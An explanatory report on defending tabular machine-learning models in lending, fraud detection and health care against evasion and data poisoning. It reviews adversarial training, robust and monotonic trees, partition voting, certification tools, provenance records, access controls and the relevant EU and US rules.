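The protection also depends heavily on which attack the developers use in step 2. Kurakin and colleagues trained an image network against a fast attack that takes a single step along the gradient. The network then correctly classified about 75% of images altered in this way and 78% of unaltered images, but only 3% of images altered by an attack that took many small steps within the same limit. A network trained against one fixed size of change also resisted only that size, so the researchers recommend varying it. A lender that trains only on incomes inflated by 4,000 may therefore get little protection against someone who adds 10,000.

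### From the raw transaction to the model

Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, built a training loop that alters raw transactions and updates the computed columns that a fraud model uses as input to match. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

Suppose purchases on a card total 1,200 over the last hour, including the current purchase of 100. If the attack lowers that purchase to 50, the software lowers the total to 1,150 and updates every ratio that uses it. Changing the time of a purchase is harder, because different purchases then fall within the last hour. Recomputing all these totals in every round would take too long, so the researchers estimated them. For busy merchants they looked up the average value at the new time, and for individual cards they trained a separate model to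 predict the change.

They also interviewed fraud experts and gave each change a cost, on a scale where making every change to the maximum costs 100:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the internet address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | Up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | Up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
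| Completely different card | 49 |

An attacker with a budget of 30 can disguise a purchase but can't switch cards. The loop starts with a LightGBM model trained on ordinary data and then works like this:

1. Pick 5% of the frauds in the training data.
2. Try the permitted changes to each one and keep those that lower its fraud score most within the budget.
3. Update the computed columns.
4. Put the altered frauds into the training data, still labelled as fraud, and continue training the model.
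5. Attack a separate set of frauds, and stop when the model no longer improves.

The search needs no gradient, so it works on boosted trees.

Melo and colleagues used about 34 million online card transactions, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. They measured a version of AUC that counts only the range where the model wrongly flags at most 1% of legitimate transactions, since a fraud team can't handle many false alarms. Moderate attacks lowered this measure by about 30% for the ordinary model, and very aggressive ones lowered it to the level of random guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage.

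Performance on unaltered transactions fell by 4% to 7%, with the largest drops in models trained against the most aggressive attacks. The drop had been only about 1% on the data from earlier weeks that the researchers used to choose settings. A bank that measures the drop only while tuning its model could therefore underestimate it.

This is some of the best evidence for banks that use boosted trees, because the attack is based on things a fraudster can change. But the test allowed the same kinds of change as the training, and Melo and colleagues call their costs illustrative. If stolen cards become cheap, a model trained against an attack budget of 30 will be exposed to attacks that its training didn't cover.

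### The peer-to-peer lending study

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tested how well protection against one attack carries over to others. They used 396,030 Lending Club loans and trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer. They then used four attacks:

- *FGSM* takes one large step along the gradient.
- *PGD* takes 40 smaller steps within the same limit.
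- *DeepFool* looks for the smallest change that flips the decision.
- *Salt-and-pepper noise* sets some values to their column's minimum or maximum, without using the model.

The gradient attacks could change only annual income, the debt-to-income ratio, the balance on revolving credit such as cards, and the share of the credit limit in use. The noise could also change the loan's purpose and the postcode. FGSM and PGD could move each number by up to a tenth of its column's range. The changes did not have to keep the columns consistent with each other, and a lender could check the balance with a credit bureau, so not all of these changes would be easy in practice.

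For adversarial training, the researchers mixed 80% ordinary rows with 20% altered ones. The table shows AUC after ordinary training and after adversarial training with PGD.

| Model | Ordinary: clean data | Ordinary: PGD | Ordinary: noise | PGD-trained: clean data | PGD-trained: PGD | PGD-trained: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.861 | 0.898 | 0.948 | 0.855 |
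| Neural network | 0.901 | 0.872 | 0.855 | 0.895 | 0.959 | 0.854 |
| Transformer | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.864 | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.861 |

The gradient attacks did moderate damage to the ordinary models. DeepFool hurt the transformer more, cutting the share of defaults the model caught from 76% to 51%. Training on either FGSM or PGD worked about as well against the other attack as against the one used in training. Neither kind of training helped against noise, and the PGD-trained models did slightly worse there than the ordinary ones.

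Training on a mixture of all four attacks gave more even results. The transformer then scored 0.903 on clean data, 0.979 under PGD and 0.875 under noise. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend such a mixture when a lender doesn't know which attack to expect.

### Why did the attack improve the predictions?

After PGD training, the transformer ranked borrowers better when the data were under attack (AUC 0.976) than when they were clean (0.902). With FGSM training, the AUC under attack reached 0.980. This is strange, because an attack should make bad borrowers harder to recognise. Melo and colleagues point out that performance under their attack cannot be better than on clean data, because the attacker never picks a change that makes fraud easier to detect.

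A similar effect in image recognition is called label leaking. Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained and tested on a one-step attack did better on altered images than on clean ones. The attack uses the correct label to decide how to change the image, and the change is so predictable that the network can learn to infer the label from it. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the effect even for attacks that don't use the correct label.

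In the lending study, the leak seems to come from which rows the attack altered. Niewzwaag and colleagues describe attacks that push defaulted loans towards "fully paid". In their results, each model correctly classifies the same share of repaid loans, to three decimals, on the clean, FGSM, PGD and DeepFool data. For the PGD-trained transformer, that share is 84.9%. Each test set has roughly 50,000 repaid loans, so altering them would almost certainly have changed the share. The gradient attacks therefore appear to have altered only the defaults, so any sign of alteration would also be a sign of default. The noise altered both groups, and the AUC on the noisy data stayed below its clean value.

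Such a change could be easy to spot. Three-quarters of the borrowers had a revolving balance of 19,620 or less. If the highest balance left after data cleaning was 250,000, a tenth of the range would be 25,000, and adding that much would more than double most borrowers' balances.

Niewzwaag and colleagues give much the same explanation, saying that the trained model learns to recognise the fixed shift. They still present the higher scores as a large gain in robustness, which is hard to accept.

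A second problem is that the PGD-trained logistic regression model may never have been tested against an attack designed for it. Logistic regression has one fixed weight per column, so an attack based on the model's own weights would make every altered default look safer. If the repaid loans stay the same, AUC can then only fall or stay level. It rose from 0.898 to 0.948, so the attack probably used another model's weights, such as the ordinary model's, unless the code contained a mistake.

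Kurakin and colleagues found that label leaking disappeared when the attack took many steps, presumably because the changes became less predictable. Label leaking could still occur here, because with fixed weights, 40 small steps in the same direction reach the same limit as one large step. The logistic regression also scored the same under FGSM and PGD.

The falls in AUC for the ordinary models are more believable, and they show a weakness. The scores of 0.95 to 0.98 mostly show that a model can recognise a familiar alteration when only defaulters use it. But in real life, some people who exaggerate their income repay. A fairer test would take every application that the trained model refuses, whatever its true outcome, and compute new alterations against that model.

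The same pattern appeared on loans from Prosper, another lending platform. The neural network's AUC fell from 0.698 to 0.587 under PGD. PGD training raised the AUC under attack to 0.822, compared with 0.703 on clean data. The clean-data scores of about 0.70 make the 0.90 on Lending Club look surprisingly high. A column in the Lending Club dataset may reveal the outcome, which could also explain why the attacks did less damage there.

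### Relying on what is hard to falsify

A bank can also make the model depend less on columns that people can easily falsify. Ordinary decision tree training picks the test that best separates good loans from bad ones, while robust tree training picks the test that best separates them after attackers have changed their records within a set limit.

Suppose a bank has 100 past loans, 40 of which defaulted. It can split them by stated income or by whether the credit bureau recorded a late payment. Of the defaulters below the income cutoff, 20 could get above it by overstating their income by up to 4,000.

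| Test | Errors if everyone is honest | Errors if those 20 lie |
|---|---|---|
| Stated income below 35,000 | 12 | 32 |
| Late payment in the last year | 18 | 18 |

Ordinary training picks income and is 88% accurate on honest applicants. Robust training picks the late payment, which lowers accuracy on honest applicants to 82% but prevents a fall to 68% when applicants lie. If fewer than 6 of the 20 would lie, the ordinary tree is still the better choice. In a model with hundreds of trees, judging each tree separately can be too pessimistic, because it assumes an applicant can claim a different income to each tree.

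A monotonic constraint requires the score to move in only one direction as a column rises. XGBoost and LightGBM both offer this option. It is useful when an attacker can change a column in only one direction, as with the number of purchases on a stolen card, which a thief can increase but not reduce. Here is an invented example in which the bank doesn't let the estimated risk fall as purchases increase:

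| Purchases in 30 days | Transactions | Frauds | Fraud rate | Estimate with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% | 0.875% |
| 6–20 | 30,000 | 150 | 0.5% | 0.875% |
| More than 20 | 5,000 | 150 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Without the constraint, a thief whose card has been used for four purchases can make two more small ones and lower the estimated risk from 2.0% to 0.5%. With it, extra purchases never lower the estimate through this column. But the model's estimates also no longer reflect that little-used cards are four times as risky as those in the middle group. Extra purchases also change other columns, such as the average amount, so the bank would have to constrain those too.

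Training a model so that false entries matter less doesn't work well for income. To make exaggeration useless, the bank would have to stop the estimated risk from falling as stated income rises, even though higher earners are usually safer borrowers. The more natural constraint is that estimated risk never rises with income, but this guarantees that exaggerating more never counts against the applicant.

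Leaving out a column completely removes the risk from false entries in it, sometimes with very little loss of accuracy. Niewzwaag and colleagues dropped employment length, which applicants can easily lie about, because it was only weakly related to repayment. The default rate was 20.7% for people with less than a year in their job and 18.4% for those with ten years or more. For more informative columns, the lender can train the model with and without the column and compare the accuracy.

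### Fifty models and a vote

None of these methods stops poisoning, because the false rows are already in the training data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit how far each false row can spread:

1. Compute a hash of each row, which is a number that depends only on the row's contents.
2. Divide the hash by 50 and use the remainder to assign the row to one of 50 groups.
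3. Train a separate model on each group.
4. Let all 50 models vote on each new record.

Suppose 36 models vote to approve a loan and 14 to refuse it. An inserted row enters one group, so it can change at most one vote. At worst, ten inserted rows change the vote to 26 to 24, and the bank still approves the loan. With eleven, the vote could tie at 25 each, and the outcome would depend on the rule for ties.

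The hash keeps the other rows in their groups when a new one is inserted. If the bank assigned rows by their position in the table, inserting one at the top would move every row below it into a different group and could change all 50 models. An ordinary random forest doesn't limit a row's influence in this way, because each row is typically used to train most of the trees.

Exact copies also have the same hash, so a thousand copies of one false loan reach only one model. An attacker can get around this by varying the copies slightly, but still needs at least eleven rows to threaten a vote of 36 to 14.

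Replacing a row can change two votes, because the edited row usually gets a new hash, so one group loses the original and another gains the false version. The guarantee therefore covers only five replacements. The same applies to label flipping if the hash includes the label. Levine and Feizi avoid this in a second version, which assigns rows without using their labels, so each flip affects only one model. This would suit a bank that trusts its application data but worries that an employee might change recorded outcomes.

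### What the guarantee assumes and costs

The 50 models must share nothing that a false row could change. Levine and Feizi corrected an earlier image-training procedure that scaled every group's data using averages from the whole dataset. A bank could make the same mistake by computing the average income before splitting the rows, and a single invented income of 50 million would then affect every model. Training on the same rows must also give the same result each time, which means fixing the row order and any random choices. Boosted trees can meet both conditions.

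The guarantee is only that the decision stays the same as it would have been without the inserted rows. If the clean models would have approved a bad loan, the guaranteed decision is still to approve it. The guarantee also doesn't cover evasion. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it covers backdoors only if the trigger wouldn't fool models trained without the poisoned rows. Some triggers that researchers have tested on tables might fail that condition, because they already pushed clean models towards the attacker's label.

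Each model sees only a small part of the data, which lowers accuracy. The last column below shows how many images an attacker can insert or delete while at least half of the test images still get a guaranteed correct answer.

| Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (50,000) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Everyday objects (50,000) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
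| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |

Using more models allows larger winning margins in principle, but makes each model worse. On the images of everyday objects, going from 50 models to 250 lowered both accuracy and protection. The version for label flips did much better on the same images because every model could learn from all of them without their labels. With 250 models, it reached 90.3% accuracy and tolerated 124 flips.

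These results don't show how much a bank would lose, but the loss would probably be larger when outcomes are rare. Splitting a table with 500 frauds among 50 models leaves about ten frauds for each. Small groups of borrowers have the same problem. If the bank has 200 past loans to self-employed people, each model is trained on about four of them. The models' predictions for such applicants would then often differ, so the guarantee would be weakest for these small groups, where poisoning is easiest.

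Even a unanimous vote of 50 models can't guarantee safety against more than 25 inserted rows. To extend the guarantee to the 101 repaid loans the broker inserted, the bank would need at least 202 models. An attack with more rows than the guarantee covers might still fail.

### Proving that one decision is safe

Another approach keeps the ordinary model and tries to prove that poisoning couldn't have changed a particular decision. In *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) ask whether the tree would give the same answer without the rows an attacker may have added. Their example has 13 rows, each labelled white or black, and up to two could be false. Checking every possibility would mean training 92 trees: one on the full table, 13 with one row missing and 78 with two missing.

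Their tool, Antidote, works with ranges instead. In the example, the record to be judged lands in a leaf with seven white rows and two black ones, so the tree predicts white with a probability of 7/9. Removing two white rows lowers this to 5/7, and removing two black ones raises it to 1. The prediction stays white throughout that range. Antidote also checks whether removing rows could have changed the test the tree uses and, if so, follows each possible test. It only has to examine the part of the tree that the record passes through.

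Antidote proved in 90 seconds that up to 192 poisoned training images could not have changed a decision tree's classification of one image of a handwritten 7. Checking this directly would have meant training about 10^432 trees. The proof is for a single tree, though, and a lender's boosted model may have hundreds that depend on each other.

Antidote can also fail to prove that a safe decision is safe, because its ranges include combinations that couldn't occur. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this for models trained by gradient steps by writing the possible false rows, every training step and the final prediction as one mathematical problem. If a solver finishes it, the result is the worst damage that any permitted attack could do.

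So far the method has worked only for small linear models, and it takes a lot of computation. The proof also assumes that the false rows replace existing ones, and that the model starts training from the same values and reads the rows in the same order each time. A bank that retrained with a different random order would need a new proof.

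## What do provenance, access control and the law add?

Provenance records let a bank or hospital trace a false row to its source, test all the rows from that source together and remove them if necessary. They can't show that an entry was true when it was written. Access controls work better against outsiders than insiders, so insiders' changes also need to be checked by a second person or against an independent record. The law adds less so far. EU rules won't require measures against poisoning until December 2027 for credit scoring and August 2028 for many medical devices, and the current US guidance for banks is unenforceable and doesn't mention poisoning.

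### What a provenance record holds

For the stated income on a loan application that came through a broker, the record might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | Web portal for broker 27 |
| Author | The account of one employee at the broker |
| Time | 3 March, 10:14 |
| Change history | Entered as 34,000; the same account changed it to 40,000 at 10:31 |
| Transformations | The bank's software divided the loan of 12,000 by the income to get 0.30 |
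| Hash | A code computed from everything above |
| Signature | Created with the broker's secret key |

The training table would contain only the 40,000 and the 0.30, so without the change history nobody at the bank would know to ask about the change made after 17 minutes. It may be an innocent correction, or the broker may have seen a refusal and entered a higher income to get approval.

The hash lets the bank detect later changes. If someone edits the income to 40,001, the bank's software computes a different code for the edited record. A hash alone doesn't help against someone who can replace both the record and its code, so the record also needs a signature. Anyone with the broker's public key can check the signature, but only someone with the secret key can create it.

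The bank can also include each entry's hash in the next entry, so that the hashes no longer match if someone rewrites or deletes an old entry. A database administrator could recompute all the hashes to hide a change, so the bank should keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the administrator can't change it.

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* proposes using authentication and provenance to protect the training data, the training software and the finished model. Protecting the data alone is not enough, because someone who can alter the training software can still compromise the model.

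But all of this shows only that an entry hasn't changed since someone signed it. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, give the example of a regulator that puts sensors around a factory to learn how its emissions affect air quality. The managers release a harmful chemical beside a sensor when they expect the air to be very good. The sensor signs a correct reading, and the model fails to learn that the chemical is harmful. Signatures on the false dialysis reports in Göttingen would likewise have been valid, though they would have shown who sent the reports.

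### Testing a whole source at once

In 2017, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, turned provenance into a filter. It works like this:

1. Group the untrusted rows by source, for example by broker.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted rows and another on all of them except one group.
3. Compare the two models on rows that the bank has verified.
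4. If the model trained without the group does better, remove the group. Then test the next one.

The bank must group its data by something the attacker can't falsify. For card fraud, Baracaldo and colleagues suggest the account a transaction is posted to, since a fraudster who misreports the transaction still can't change the account.

The dishonest broker's 101 false repaid loans show why grouping helps. Suppose the bank earns 500 on a repaid loan and loses 2,000 on a default, so it breaks even at a default rate of 20%. It tests its models on 100 verified loans to self-employed people, 30 of which defaulted.

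| Broker's loans in the training data | Predicted default rate | Decision for this group | Profit on the verified loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | Refuse everyone | 0 |
| One | 29.9% | Refuse everyone | 0 |
| All 101 | 19.9% | Approve everyone | −25,000 |

RONI would accept each of the 101 loans, but testing them together reveals a loss of 25,000.

The bank has to choose its measure carefully, though. Baracaldo and colleagues used accuracy in their experiments, but here the filter would keep the broker's false loans if it used accuracy, because approving everyone is right for 70 of the 100 verified loans and refusing everyone is right for only 30. The method works with any measure, and a lender would do better with one that reflects the cost of each mistake.

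The main experiments used an artificial dataset with two columns and two classes. In one experiment, two of the 12 simulated devices sent only poisoned rows, which lowered accuracy by about 20% without a defence. The filter needed at least 120 verified rows to help, and with 280 its detection was close to perfect. RONI did poorly even with more verified rows. The filter also takes less computation, because it retrains the model once for each source, while RONI retrains it at least once for each row.

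The next table shows accuracy in per cent as the share of dishonest devices rises, with 50 rows from each device. Guessing would give 50%.

| Dishonest devices | No defence | RONI | Filter by source | Perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 93.1 |
| 30% | 50.2 | 50.6 | 73.0 | 92.6 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 83.3 | 92.5 |
| 70% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 91.4 |

When few devices were dishonest, the filter did worse than no defence. It removes any source whose absence improves accuracy even slightly, so it will remove some honest sources by chance. In their follow-up paper, Baracaldo and colleagues therefore measured how much accuracy changed when they removed rows known to be honest. They then removed a source only if its effect exceeded the average of those changes by more than one standard deviation.

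The filter doesn't seem to fail at a fixed share of dishonest sources. In the 2017 tests with 100 rows per device, it stopped helping once half of the devices were dishonest, but with 50 rows it still helped a little at 70%. In the follow-up, which used the stricter rule and 100 rows per device, the filter also had some benefit at 70%.

Each simulated device supplied either only genuine data or only false data, which makes the false data easier to filter out. If a broker mixed 101 false loans with 1,000 genuine ones, the false loans could be much harder to remove, because deleting the whole group might make the model worse for other borrowers. Like RONI, the filter would miss a backdoor.

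When a lender has thousands of brokers, removing any one broker's data barely changes the model. The follow-up therefore suggests picking 10 to 20 sources at random, training a model on them with and without the suspect, and averaging the difference over several draws.

### When sources work together

A bank with no verified rows has to test its models on data that may contain false rows. Baracaldo and colleagues split each source's rows between training and testing, and judge a source by removing its rows from both. In a 2017 simulation, one source inserted some rows that shifted the model's decision boundary and others whose labels matched the shifted boundary. Removing the source from the training data alone lowered accuracy from 82% to 78%, which made the source look useful. Removing it from the test data as well raised accuracy from 82% to 93%.

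Two sources can evade this check together. In the follow-up's simulation, source A shifted the decision boundary and source B supplied rows that the shifted boundary classified correctly. Removing A lowered accuracy from 89% to 78%, so A passed the check. Source B can also supply rows that make an honest source look harmful.

In both cases the method could still detect B, so the remedy is to remove B and test the others again. With 12 sources, this raises the number of tests from 12 to up to about 144. Even then, the filter needs most of the data to be unpoisoned. In a test on handwritten digits that used no verified rows, it no longer helped once 25% of the data was poisoned.

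Verified rows don't completely solve collusion. If two brokers each insert 101 false repaid loans, removing either broker's loans still leaves 101, and the bank still approves everyone, so neither broker appears to do any harm. For future work, Baracaldo and colleagues suggest starting with trusted rows instead and adding one source at a time. That would catch both brokers, because adding either one's loans to the bank's own 200 changes the decision.

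But 12 brokers with ten false loans each would pass both tests if the bank looked only at decisions. Removing one broker's loans lowers the total from 120 false loans to 110, still enough to get everyone approved, and adding one broker's loans to the clean data lowers the default rate only to 28.6%. To find them, the bank would have to group brokers by something they share, such as an owner, a payment account or a computer.

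### One batch of loans, from entry to repair

Suppose a bank wants more data on self-employed borrowers. A broker sends it a file of 120 past loans, supposedly made by other lenders and all marked "repaid", but half of them never existed. At the same bank, an employee wants to change 21 recorded defaults to "repaid", which would also bring self-employed borrowers below the 20% threshold.

The first control is least-privilege access, which gives each account only the permissions its owner needs. The broker can upload the file to a holding area but can't write to the training table. This doesn't stop the employee, who needs permission to record outcomes.

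To guard against the employee, the bank needs a second person to check each change to an outcome against the bank's payment records before approving it. An approver who sees only a request to correct "defaulted" to "repaid" can't judge it and may approve it anyway. Two employees working together can still get changes through, unless the software takes outcomes directly from the payment records.

The broker's loans stay in quarantine, outside the training data, while the bank checks them. If the bank tries to trace ten randomly chosen loans to actual payments, the chance that all ten are genuine is less than one in a thousand. Quarantine doesn't normally catch the employee's edits, because those rows entered the training table long ago. The bank can fix this by sending every edited row back into quarantine.

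Suppose staff skip the tracing in March, and all 120 loans enter version 13 of the training table. The bank keeps every version and stores its hash with the model trained on it. Comparing versions 12 and 13 later would reveal the new rows and any outcomes the employee had changed.

Keeping the old model may also help the bank notice the problem sooner. Abtahi and colleagues propose running earlier versions of a medical model alongside the current one and having clinicians review the cases where the outputs differ. At this bank, the outputs would differ for every self-employed applicant. The proposal is untested, and real changes in borrowers or patients would also cause differences.

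In September, one of the other lenders says it never made the loans. The bank can put the version 12 model back into use that day. It then deletes the broker's batch from the current table, keeping the genuine loans added since March, and trains a new model. It also has to find any other models trained on the same table.

The last step is to rescore every application since March with the clean model. If 400 self-employed people applied and the bank approved them all, it should now expect about 120 defaults. It can't cancel those loans, but it can set money aside for the losses. If the attack had caused refusals instead, the bank would have to reconsider those applications. A hospital whose model was attacked might have to examine patients again.

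For this review, the bank needs to have stored each application and the model version that scored it. If the model has a live context, the bank also needs to store the rows the model read, because an attacker can delete a false row afterwards, as *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* points out.

| Control | Broker with false loans | Employee who changes outcomes |
|---|---|---|
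| Least-privilege access | Keeps the broker out of the training table | No effect if the job includes recording outcomes |
| Second approval of outcome changes | No effect | Stops one person acting alone |
| Quarantine | Stops the batch if staff trace the loans | Works only if edited rows return to it |
| Dataset versions | Identify the inserted rows | Identify the changed outcomes |
| Rollback, retraining and review | Limit the damage | Limit the damage |

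An administrator who can change the data, the permissions and the logs could defeat most of these controls. The usual protection is to divide those powers between people in different teams.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on high-risk systems. These include models that assess a person's creditworthiness and models used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The Act exempts fraud detection from the credit category, so fraud models, which criminals have a reason to evade, generally fall outside these duties. Emergency triage systems are also high-risk. So is an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the device.

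The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delayed these duties, which were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

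Article 10 of the EU AI Act, as amended, requires developers to have suitable practices for managing training data, covering how they collected it and where it came from (*Article 10 Data and data governance*). activeMind.legal's *Article 10*, which gives the wording before the amendment, also lists annotation and labelling, and the 2026 regulation did not change that part. The data must also be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Davenport (2025) quotes these criteria in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, a set of slides on the technical standards meant to support the article. A provenance record would be a natural way to document the origin of the data, but Article 10 doesn't mention poisoning.

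Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter them, which the law firm Lewis Silkin describes as one of the Act's more novel duties. The quoted phrase fits a hacker better than an employee with permission to edit outcomes. However, a later sentence calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and evasion, where appropriate, and doesn't limit these to attacks by outsiders. The article sets no particular test or pass mark.

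Under the 2026 regulation, a high-risk system will also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, and meets certain conditions in that act. What some software vendors must do about poisoning may therefore depend largely on how assessors apply the Cyber Resilience Act.

### What US authorities recommend

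American banks used to follow a guidance letter on model risk called SR 11-7. In April 2026, three banking regulators replaced it with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The Federal Reserve's attached *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

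It covers ordinary statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to a credit model built from boosted trees. It recommends that banks assess data quality, have independent experts challenge their models, and compare predictions with real outcomes. The same principles apply to data from outside suppliers, which would include the broker's file. It also recommends that banks consider the combined risk when several models rely on the same data.

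These practices are useful, but the guidance never mentions poisoning, and a bank could follow all of it without looking for an attacker. Comparing predictions with outcomes would eventually reveal that too many self-employed borrowers were defaulting, though perhaps only after a year or more. The comparison would almost certainly miss a backdoor that nobody had used yet.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical device software. It lists data poisoning and evasion as threats and recommends that manufacturers include suitable cybersecurity testing in their applications to the agency. Abtahi and colleagues, who reviewed FDA guidance and privacy law, say that regulators and clinical validation rarely require tests of how well a model withstands attacks.

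The most practical advice on provenance is the joint guidance on securing AI data that security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published in May 2025. It lists maliciously modified data as one of three main risks and recommends tracking provenance, verifying data with hashes and signing trusted changes. NIST's AI 100-2, a taxonomy rather than a set of rules, classifies poisoning attacks and their defences in more detail.

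| Text | Binding? | Names poisoning? | Test or process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Yes, from 2027 or 2028 | No | Process for managing data |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Yes, from 2027 or 2028 | Yes | Protective measures, no set test |
| US bank guidance SR 26-2 | No | No | General model testing and monitoring |
| FDA draft guidance, 2025 | No | Yes | Recommends security testing |
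| Joint guidance on AI data, 2025 | No | Yes | Recommends mostly processes |
| NIST AI 100-2 | No | Yes | Neither |

None of the six requires a bank or hospital to test whether its controls catch harmless false rows planted in a copy of its training data.

### Keeping records and deleting them

Investigators want detailed records kept for years, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need and often gives people a right to have their data erased. A bank can refuse to erase records that another law requires it to keep, but that duty may not justify keeping a copy of every loan in every old version of a training table.

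Erasure also complicates rollback. If a borrower's row has been in the table since version 12, the bank has to delete it from every stored version, and the old hashes will no longer match. If the bank restores a backup, it has to repeat the deletion. It could keep a signed log of deletions to explain the mismatches, as long as the log doesn't identify the borrower.

Keeping only a hash of the deleted row may not be enough, because a program can guess the contents. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, and a computer can hash them all almost instantly. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random number to each row before hashing it, then deleting that number along with the row.

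Abtahi and colleagues describe a related problem in health care, in which a hypothetical group of fake patients tells the same scripted story at several hospitals. Each record would look normal by itself, so detecting the pattern would require comparing patients across hospitals. They argue that GDPR and HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, may restrict such comparisons. They haven't measured how often this happens. Hospitals could limit the conflict with these laws by sharing only counts, such as how many new patients gave a particular history in a week, though very small counts can still identify people.

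The 2026 EU regulation addresses part of this tension. As an exception, developers may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias in a high-risk system if other data would not be enough. Such a check could uncover an attack on one group of borrowers or patients. But developers must control and document access to the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. If someone suspects months later that poisoned rows caused the bias, the developers may already have deleted the data they used to find it.
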